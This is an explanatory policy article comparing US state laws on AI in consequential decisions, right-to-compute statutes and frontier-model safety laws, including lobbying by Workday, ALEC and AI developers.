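After getting Connecticut's privacy law passed in 2022, state senator James Maroney proposed SB 2, which would have set rules for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators in other states introduced bills with the same structure. Colorado enacted one in 2024 but replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before companies had to comply. Texas and Utah passed lighter laws, and Virginia's legislature passed a bill that the governor vetoed. SB 2 twice passed Connecticut's Senate but died in the House.

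### How the bills were meant to work

A report by the Future of Privacy Forum found that most state legislators who wanted to regulate AI chose to regulate its use in "consequential" decisions. Their bills usually divide duties between developers, which build an AI system or substantially change it, and deployers, which use it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the law without meaning to discriminate.

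If a warehouse operator bought software to score job applicants, the 2024 act would have required the developer to tell the operator what kind of data it had trained the software on, how it had tested for bias and what limitations it knew of. The operator would have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the software's purpose, data, performance and foreseeable risks of discrimination. It would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any major change to the software.

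The operator would also have had to tell applicants about the software before using it to make decisions about them. It would have had to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with a human reviewer if technically feasible. If it discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to inform the attorney general.

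Enforcement of these duties was light. Only the attorney general could bring a case under the act. If a company had followed the required steps, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. Companies did not have to publish their impact assessments, and the public could not get them through open-records requests. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment and the risk programme.

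### Where the text came from

Maroney had already used a working group of legislators from many states to align their privacy bills, and he did the same for AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that had answered Virginia legislators' questions about privacy, helped run the AI group. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the 2024 act, joined the group and modelled his bill on SB 2.

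Workday, which makes personnel software, also supplied text. In early 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* compared a confidential draft of the company's model bill with bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington, and found language in all six that closely resembled central parts of the draft. Maroney said Workday executives had sent him their model bill and he had considered its ideas. One of the executives also presented the company's approach to his working group.

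In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's press release for her bill quoted Workday lobbyist Chandler Morse, who said the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development." Clyde Shavers, who sponsored the bill in Washington, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies to avoid conflicting rules between states. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, so its wording may have reached those states through other legislators.

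The most disputed part of Workday's model was the test for which software it covered. The rules applied only to tools designed and marketed, or modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a decision. If the warehouse's recruiter interviewed the 20 applicants with the highest scores and chose among them, the operator could say that the recruiter had controlled the decision, even though the software had eliminated the other 480. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law." An employer that judged itself exempt would not have to tell applicants about the software.

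Workday replied that the law should distinguish between software that makes a decision and software that informs a person who remains accountable for it. This distinction makes sense because a company that faces the same duties either way has less reason to keep a person in charge. But a test is easy to abuse if it depends on the employer's own account of who made the decision.

The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, calls proposals of this kind "Workday Bills". CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) lists Colorado among at least 11 states where legislators introduced them. But Colorado's 2024 act covered any AI output that assisted in a decision and could change the outcome, not just output that met the controlling-factor test. That would include the warehouse's scores. So bills with the same structure could differ greatly in how much they covered.

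### Too weak or too strict?

Labour and civil rights groups had two objections that applied to both Colorado's act and Workday's model: companies would assess their own systems, with no independent audit, and people could not sue over violations. Workday defended impact assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that state officials would oversee compliance with the California bill. Critics doubted that those officials had the staff or expertise to check AI in every workplace.

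Colorado's act gave rejected applicants no right to sue over a missing notice or impact assessment, but it left existing discrimination law intact, so they could still sue for discrimination. Derek Mobley, for example, is suing Workday under existing law. He says its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs and is more likely to reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday says the case has no merit. Applicants who never learn that software scored them are unlikely to bring such a case, so the duty to give notice matters even to people who can already sue.

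Unions have backed a different kind of bill, which would cover electronic monitoring as well as automated decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* describes such bills in California, Massachusetts and other states. They would apply to firms of every size and protect independent contractors as well as employees.

Business groups and free-market think tanks such as the R Street Institute objected that the Colorado design copied Europe's approach of regulating a technology before anyone had shown harm, and that its paperwork would burden smaller companies most. Technology companies also warned that businesses would avoid Colorado, according to *Colorado Act Legislation* by the law firm Taft.

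Both sides may be right. Impact assessments cost companies money whether or not they prevent discrimination, and they may do little for workers if nobody outside the company reads them.

### Colorado replaced its own act

Colorado has not yet enforced any of this. The replacement act, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules for it by then. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed the effective date in late November.

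A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Under an order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), xAI can ask the court to block the law up to 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules for the 2024 act or any replacement. The state cannot penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). If the attorney general adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI could file as late as 12 January. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the state could not penalise violations that occurred up to 15 March.

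Accounts differ on whom the pause protects. Bloomberg Government reported in April that the state would not enforce the law until the court ruled, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce it against xAI. Separately, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in a court filing that he did not intend to enforce either act against anyone until the rulemaking was over.

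The 2024 act had weak support from the start. It passed the House 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026, the National Law Review reported. But legislators ended the 2025 session without changing it.

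Polis then put the act on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. Rodriguez offered a version that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination, so a victim could have collected full damages from either company, regardless of which was more at fault. Leading Democrats thought they had a deal on Sunday night, but by Monday morning it was falling apart, mainly over liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

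Rodriguez blamed the technology industry. In a speech reported by the Kiowa County Press, he said that consumer groups, educators, unions and other businesses had accepted the compromise, but technology companies would rather go back to the 2024 act. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short" and called for clearer, more practical rules. Legislators instead delayed the act until 30 June 2026. Because the act's requirements had not yet taken effect, technology companies lost little by waiting for better terms.

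In March 2026, a working group appointed by Colorado governor Jared Polis proposed a narrower law with a 90-day cure period, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, after xAI had sued, and Polis signed it 13 days later. On liability, the law makes each company responsible for its own share of the fault and creates no new joint liability. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

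| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Paperwork | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment for most deployers | Records kept for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Given to each person, with the system's purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction of data, and human review if technically feasible | Explanation of the system's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
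| Reports to the attorney general | Any discrimination discovered, within 90 days | None |
| Right to cure | No fixed period, but a defence for companies that find and fix their own violations and follow a recognised framework | 60 days until 2030 if a fix is possible, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Small deployers | Partial exemption below 50 employees | No exemption based on size |

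The new act, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is milder overall but stricter in some respects. A human reviewer must have training, the power to change the decision and enough information to understand the software's output, and may not accept that output by default. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. Without this rule, a software company could sell a biased hiring tool and require the employer to cover any resulting damages.

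Software is still covered if it affects a decision by ranking or scoring people and its role is more than trivial. The warehouse's software would therefore remain covered, though it might not be under Workday's test. But the operator would no longer have to check the software for bias every year, and a rejected applicant would have to ask for human review.

Enforcement may also be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year and assumed that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

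The new act's sponsors argued that someone who loses a job or health care because of automated technology deserves to know why and to correct mistakes, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The co-sponsor, James Coleman, added that the rules were "reasonable for businesses to comply with."

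Colorado is the clearest case of a milder AI law displacing a stricter one, because the stricter one was already law and its duties would have begun on 30 June if legislators had done nothing. The 2024 act had lost support before Rodriguez introduced the milder bill, SB 26-189, so the bill did not cause that loss. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the act, President Trump had ordered a campaign against state AI laws, and Weiser had promised not to enforce the act for the time being. Without the new bill, Colorado would more likely have had another delay or a long court case than prompt enforcement of the 2024 act.

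The replacement also weakens the case against Colorado in court. The Justice Department argued that the 2024 act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups and exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The 2026 act contains neither provision, so a milder law may be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

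The dispute has moved to the attorney general's rules, which can clarify what it means for software to "materially influence" a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks for a narrower reading of that phrase and at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules, so even the milder law has given them a new opportunity to campaign.

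### Texas replaced a duty with a test of intent

Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, HB 1709, would have placed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, as Colorado's 2024 act did. He replaced it with a milder bill, HB 149, which became the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act.

| | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, in force since January 2026 |
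|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination | Ban on using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Impact assessments | Regular assessments by deployers | None |
| Telling people about AI | Required for high-risk systems | Required of government bodies and health-care providers |
| Right to cure | 30 days | 60 days |

HB 149's intent requirement matters most. If the warehouse's software rejected older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones, HB 1709 would have made the operator show what it had done to foresee and prevent the problem. Under HB 149, intent would be difficult to prove without incriminating emails or similar evidence, and an operator that never tested its software may have no records showing that it even knew about the problem.

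The longer cure period matters less because few companies will violate the discrimination rule. Both bills relied on the attorney general for enforcement, and neither included a general right to sue.

Both versions also included a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox in HB 1709 would have offered relief from the bill's demanding new duties. HB 149 has few such duties, so its sandbox mainly frees companies from licensing and other rules in older Texas laws.

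HB 149's ban on local AI rules, by contrast, matters more because the state's own rules are light. Texas does not require employers to test hiring software for bias, and the ban stops cities from requiring it.

HB 149's stated aims are to advance the responsible development of AI and to protect people from known and reasonably foreseeable risks. It passed both chambers almost unanimously. HB 1709 never reached a floor vote in either chamber, so there is no count of how many members would have supported it.

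In Texas, a permissive bill replaced a stricter one, HB 1709, and the same legislator, Capriglione, wrote both. He changed course after business and conservative groups attacked HB 1709. The milder bill was probably a response to that opposition, since he had little reason to abandon his own proposal if he thought it could pass. His switch still removed the stricter bill's main advocate. Debra Entenman's switch had the same effect when Washington debated facial recognition.

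### Utah started with disclosure

Utah passed a light law, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in 2024, before either state. Its sponsor, Senator Kirk Cullimore, had also sponsored the state's business-friendly privacy law. The act required businesses to tell customers they were dealing with generative AI if the customers asked. People in licensed occupations, such as doctors, had to disclose it without being asked. The act also specified that companies could not escape consumer protection law by blaming their AI.

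The same act created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to study the technology and recommend rules. Companies can apply to the office for a regulatory mitigation agreement, the same kind of temporary relief that ALEC's model AI bill offers. ALEC finished its model bill several months after Utah's law passed, so ALEC may have used the law as a template.

In 2025 legislators narrowed the disclosure duty. Companies now have to disclose their use of AI only when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals must volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive personal data or significant advice. A company also gets a safe harbour if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout it. In the same session, they passed separate rules for mental-health chatbots and extended the original act's expiry date to July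 2027.

No Colorado-style bill was close to passing in Utah, so the state's law did not displace one. It may still have made one less likely, since legislators can point to the office and say they are studying the problem. But an expiry date forces them to return to the subject, when they can add rules. The chatbot law shows they were willing to regulate a specific danger even as they relaxed the general rule.

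### Virginia and Connecticut had the votes but not the governor

Virginia's HB 2094 came closer to becoming law than HB 1709 did. The bill, introduced by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It was narrower than Colorado's 2024 act because its main duties applied only when an AI system's output was the "principal basis" for a decision. Only the attorney general could enforce it.

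Both chambers narrowly passed the bill, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. He said it would discourage investment and burden small firms, and that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. The bill's supporters were far short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

No milder AI bill displaced HB 2094, but the veto suggests another way that weak laws can prevent stronger ones. One of Virginia's existing privacy laws, the act that began as an Amazon lobbyist's draft, lets people opt out of some automated profiling. This gave the governor a reason to say that protection was already in place, though he had other objections and might have vetoed the bill anyway.

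Maldonado responded by looking for something that could pass. "I'm not intimidated, but we also have to be practical," she said in Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback*, which found that legislators in several states were narrowing their bills. The governor had rejected her own bill even though it was already a compromise.

In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont's opposition had a similar effect at an earlier stage. The Senate passed SB 2 in 2024, but the House did not take it up after Lamont threatened a veto. A weaker version passed the Senate in 2025 and also stalled in the House. Maroney had a Senate majority for broad rules in both years, when the state did not yet have a milder AI law that could have satisfied the demand for them.

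Connecticut passed an AI law, the CART Act, in 2026, but only after broader bills had failed, as with the state's privacy law. One of its first requirements, which took effect in October, is that employers announcing mass layoffs disclose whether AI played a part, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill failed in California, but the state's privacy agency wrote stricter rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. The rules cover only software that substantially replaces human judgment, so the warehouse's software could fall outside them if a recruiter properly reviews each score. The agency did not need a new vote in the legislature because California's privacy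 law had already given it the power to write rules.

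## What would a "right to compute" law prevent?

California's privacy agency could write its own rules on automated decisions because voters gave it that power in a 2020 ballot initiative. A right-to-compute law makes such powers harder to use by limiting the rules that government may impose on anyone who owns or uses computing resources. It imposes few duties on companies. Montana passed the first such law, SB 212, in April 2025.

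### A harder test for government to pass

Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and infrastructure, so the act covers everything from a laptop to a data centre.

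Courts call this test strict scrutiny. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that they usually reserve it for the most fundamental rights, such as free speech. Under the ordinary test for business regulation, a challenger must show that a rule has no reasonable connection to any legitimate purpose, and most rules survive. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that its purpose is vital and that no less restrictive rule would achieve it. The Montana Supreme Court's *416 Mont. 44* describes how a lower court applied strict scrutiny to a state election law and struck it down. The law stopped people who would turn 18 in the month before an election from voting absentee.

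Montana's act lists four interests that count as compelling:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk-management policy
- addressing fraud and deception
- protecting people from deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content that someone knowingly distributes
- preventing or ending nuisances that data centres cause

A government can argue for other interests, but it must convince a court that they are equally important.

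It is unclear how often the test applies. The act describes a restriction on computing as one "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could read this as a finding that every such restriction infringes those rights, or as something a challenger must prove before the test applies. The act adds little under the second reading, because Montana's courts already apply strict scrutiny to laws that infringe fundamental rights.

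The act's only duty for companies applies when AI controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant. The operator must develop a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, but it may do this after it starts using the AI, and the act sets no penalty for not having a policy. The duty covers only AI that makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. In Colorado's 2024 act, the term meant decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. If Montana's courts adopted that meaning, the duty might not cover software that balances the load on a power grid.

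### Agencies and cities are bound, but a later legislature is not

The act defines government to include the state, its counties and cities, and every branch of each. That seems to include the legislature, but the act is an ordinary statute, so it cannot bind later legislatures. If Montana's legislators decided in 2027 to make employers test hiring software for bias, they could add a sentence exempting that law from the act. Agencies and local governments cannot exempt their own rules, because they get their powers from the legislature. For them the act works as preemption, though it sets a test for their rules instead of banning them outright.

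Montana's legislators kept regulating AI themselves. In the same session, they passed bills on election deepfakes and on the use of AI to copy someone's likeness, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*.

A constitutional amendment would bind legislators too, because courts can strike down statutes that conflict with it. Representative Keith Ammon proposed one in New Hampshire in 2025, but the House killed it. Montana's act instead declares that the state constitution's existing rights to property and free expression include a right to compute. Courts have the final say on what the constitution means. If they accepted that reading, the constitution, not the act, would require later legislatures to respect the right.

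This limit matters because many of the AI rules that supporters dislike are state statutes. Barkley and Chinault, of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, write that a right to compute would give Coloradans "a defense" against requirements like those in the state's 2024 AI act. But legislators who wanted such requirements could pass them in a later law. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) recommends right-to-compute laws as a model for other states, but adds that Congress still needs to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Within a legislature, a right-to-compute statute can at most help opponents block a strict bill by giving them a principle to cite.

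### Would a county's pause on data centres survive?

In July 2026 Missoula County stopped companies from building or expanding data centres for up to a year. It was the first Montana county to do so, according to Montana Public Radio's *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development* (2026). All thirty members of the public who spoke at the hearing supported the pause, Fairbanks reported in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. Nobody appears to have challenged the pause under the Right to Compute Act, but it is an example of how such a challenge might work.

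A developer could easily show that a county is a government entity and that a data centre is computing infrastructure. The county could reply that it had restricted the use of land, not computing, and had not infringed anyone's fundamental rights. If the judge agreed, the ordinary test would apply and the county would probably win.

Under strict scrutiny, the county would need a compelling interest. *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation* (Drew, 2026) reports that the county's resolution cited noise, vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use. Noise and pollution that reach the neighbours fit the act's exception for nuisances. Energy use fits less well, but the county's planning director, Karen Hughes, described energy and water consumption as the crux of the emergency.

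The county would have most trouble showing that the pause was narrowly tailored. The pause stops every new data centre, whatever its size or cooling method, and a developer could propose a milder rule, such as a noise limit at the property line. The county could answer that the pause is temporary and that its 2021 rules do not cover these effects. But it wants the pause partly to study them, and the act requires it to show beforehand that the restriction is necessary. A noise limit based on measurements would be easier to defend.

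A city that made a warehouse operator test its hiring software for bias would face a similar problem. Preventing discrimination is not on the act's list, although courts have treated it as a compelling interest in other cases. The city would also have to prove that existing discrimination law was not enough.

Local governments can lose such disputes even without a right-to-compute law. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) describes how Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after a developer's side sued it in federal court. State legislatures can also override local rules directly. The Montana Legislature's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets, MCA* (2025) bars cities and counties from keeping cryptocurrency mines out of industrial zones. Josh Slotnick, a Missoula County commissioner, warned that the legislature had "a proud tradition of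 undoing what Missoula County has done".

No court appears to have applied the Right to Compute Act yet. The act does not create a right to sue, but Counsel Stack's *Montana Statutes* lists it in a chapter of Montana's code that also has a section on suits to invalidate state agency action. That section's title does not mention counties, so someone challenging a county might need another way to sue.

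### Who should have to prove their case?

Supporters base their case on property rights and free expression. Barkley and Chinault argue that Americans have long been free to own tools and experiment with them, from the printing press to the personal computer. They worry that a family might need special approval to run a home server, or that a start-up might need a licence to release software. In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, Ammon said heavy regulation could leave "three giant companies controlling the whole space". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said a right to compute would make innovators "innocent until proven guilty".

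Supporters also point out that fraud and theft would remain illegal. In *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, Morabito told legislators on behalf of ALEC that the right was not a "blank check" for harmful conduct.

Leslie Zellers, a lawyer who campaigns against state limits on local government, replied in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that nobody has an absolute right to do anything. Indoor smoking bans limit smokers' freedom in order to protect other people, and Zellers thinks AI rules can be justified in the same way, for example when they protect older people from scams. Montana's act accepts fraud prevention as a compelling interest, but a city would still have to prove that its rule was necessary and narrow. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants AI rules that also support competition, called the idea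 "deeply out of touch" with public opinion.

The disagreement is partly about what to do when evidence is scarce. People may suffer harms that a precautionary rule would have prevented if the government must prove harm before it regulates, but a government that can regulate without that proof may block useful products for no good reason. The ordinary test leaves most of these choices to elected officials, while strict scrutiny gives judges much more say.

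Critics also argue that the laws would mainly benefit large corporations, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Companies that build data centres would gain from weaker local rules. But as far as is known, think tanks and activists wrote the first bills, not technology companies.

### Montana's law came before ALEC's model

Montana's bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board. Tanner Avery of the institute said the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI bills introduced across the country in 2024. Ammon got the idea for the New Hampshire amendment from a model policy on the right to compute that activist Steve Cobb had already written.

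Zolnikov's bill was introduced on 24 January 2025 and became law on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). ALEC adopted its model on 11 August, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. ALEC credits Montana's law with helping to inspire the model (Morabito, 2026, *State AI Policy Toolkit*). Gizmodo's article described the law as nearly identical to model legislation that ALEC had drafted, which could suggest instead that Montana copied ALEC.

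The wording supports ALEC's account. The table compares the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Zolnikov introduced it, with the enacted version, ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* and New Hampshire's later HB 1124.

| | Montana, as introduced | Montana, as enacted | ALEC's model | New Hampshire's HB 1124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights cited | Property, free expression | Property, free expression | Property, free expression | Property, free expression, privacy |
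| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Protecting the public | Protecting the public | Protecting the public |
| Does the test cover fees? | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Duty for AI-controlled infrastructure | Ability to return to human control, and a backup plan tested every year | Risk-management policy | None | None |

ALEC's model includes the changes that Montana's legislators made to their bill during the session. It lists risk policies for infrastructure as a compelling interest, a phrase the legislators added by amendment, but it leaves out the duty to have such a policy. Although the model has nine sections, it refers in places to "sections 1 through 7", which is Montana's numbering.

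The original bill required operators to be able to switch off an AI system's control of infrastructure and return to human control within a reasonable time. Zolnikov, who had resisted technology companies' attempts to weaken his privacy bill in 2023, requested the amendment that removed this requirement. ALEC then dropped the remaining duty, so the text that other states could copy put no duties on companies.

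### Few copies became law

New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. Ammon's HB 1124 (text in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail*, 2026) would have barred any government entity from restricting lawful computing unless the restriction passed strict scrutiny. This wording avoids the ambiguity in Montana's, since a challenger would not first have to prove that a restriction infringed some other right.

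A New Hampshire House committee approved HB 1124 by 15 to 0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), ALEC Action urged the Senate to make New Hampshire the second state with a right-to-compute law. But the Senate's judiciary committee voted 5 to 0 to send the bill to interim study, and the full Senate agreed on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). The bill did not become law, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms.

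Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia also introduced right-to-compute bills. The Ohio and South Carolina versions kept a requirement to write risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. In 2025, Arizona passed a much narrower law that stops local governments from restricting a person's use of computing power at home.

Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted 12 bills in nine states by late April 2026. The centre, where Zellers works, sorted ten of them into three groups:

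- Five right-to-compute bills, including New Hampshire's failed amendment.
- Three bills in Georgia and Florida that would restrict local governments' dealings with foreign-run AI.
- Two bills, in Illinois and New Hampshire, that would expressly override local AI rules, as Texas's 2025 act already does.

Four of the 12 bills had failed by then, and HB 1124 stalled the following month. The centre had not tracked AI bills in earlier years, so its count does not show whether such bills are becoming more common. The foreign-AI bills restrict the use of some AI instead of protecting it.

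Public anger about data centres may make right-to-compute bills harder to pass. About 11 percent of data-centre bills in the 2026 legislatures offered new or larger incentives, down from 32 percent in an earlier set of bills, according to Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026).

### ALEC's other AI bills

ALEC's February 2026 toolkit promotes seven model policies. The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* from Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, offers four proposals, three of which overlap with ALEC's.

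| Proposal | Promoted by | Effect on companies and other private users |
|---|---|---|
| Right to compute | Both | Makes new restrictions harder to impose |
| AI Tax Non-Discrimination Act | Both | Prevents taxes that single out AI |
| AI office or regulatory sandbox | Both | Temporary relief from some rules for approved participants |
| Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act | ALEC | Confirms that existing discrimination law covers AI |
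| Two acts on sexual deepfakes | ALEC | Add bans on AI-made child sexual abuse material and on sharing intimate deepfakes without consent |
| Resolution supporting free-market solutions | ALEC | States a preference for existing law and adds no duties |
| Idaho's SB 1067 | Americans for Prosperity | Prevents state and local rules that disrupt the development, training or use of AI |

Only the two deepfake acts add prohibitions for private people or companies, and Morabito cites a count showing that at least 46 states already had laws on such material. The playbook recommends the Montana law and adds no duties beyond any in that law. Americans for Prosperity considers new AI regulation unnecessary for now.

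ALEC's discrimination bill is the most direct alternative to a Colorado-style law. Morabito argues that states can "allay the public's fears" by punishing discrimination without regulating the tools. Under this bill, the warehouse operator would not have to test its hiring software or tell applicants that the software had scored them. If legislators accepted the bill as an answer to public concern, they might not pass those requirements.

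Idaho's SB 1067 would have gone further than Montana's act. It would have banned a broad class of AI rules outright instead of letting governments try to justify them. The bill did not get past committee.

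## Are the frontier AI laws a ceiling or a floor?

ALEC and Americans for Prosperity want states to impose few new duties on AI companies. Since September 2025, however, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. No state's law can legally limit what another state requires, but the first law works much like a ceiling if later states only copy it, and like a floor if they build on it. OpenAI wants later states to match the earlier ones, while Anthropic wants them to go further.

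### California's second attempt

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first bill in the country to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, explain that it covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have been liable if a model caused or materially enabled "critical harms". They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and cloud-computing companies would have had to monitor their customers' AI work. Critics worried about the shutdown rule's effect on open-source models and about surveillance by cloud companies.

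Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that year. He said it applied strict standards to models because of their size, without adequately considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. OpenAI's lobbyists had urged him to veto it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the new liability and concentrated on disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other differences. SB 1047 required yearly independent audits and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 requires no audits and usually allows 15 days. SB 1047's penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums would be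 $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before it reached Newsom. In September 2025 they removed a requirement for outside audits, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. An earlier version would have let the attorney general change the threshold for coverage. Under the final law, a state department recommends updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), but legislators have to pass them.

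OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a letter asking Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both, so its proposal would have required little more of it. But the enacted law lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if California has designated that standard as substantially equivalent. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, although the company too said it would prefer federal rules.

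Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the law a step forward but wanted stronger outside evaluation. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it could squeeze out start-ups, although its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Brookings, much of the law codifies what large companies already said they were doing.

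SB 53 gave the next governor who considered a strict bill a milder law to point to. It did not displace SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The act would have barred developers from releasing a model in the state if doing so created an unreasonable risk of an incident causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training, whatever their revenue.

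Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to negotiate changes. OpenAI pressed her to match California's law instead of exceeding it, according to the legal news site Terms.Law (2026). She signed the act in December, and an amended version then replaced much of it with California's structure.

New York dropped its ban on risky releases, which has no counterpart in California's or Illinois's law, and narrowed its act's coverage. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training but earned $50 million a year would have faced the original act's full duties, but it is exempt from the heaviest ones under the amended act. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, and it can fine repeat offenders more than California can.

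This is fairly strong evidence that a mild law held back a stricter one. The RAISE Act had already passed both chambers, and California's law gave Hochul a ready-made alternative. But she might have vetoed the original or demanded similar cuts anyway. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he had no milder law to point to.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The table draws mainly on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

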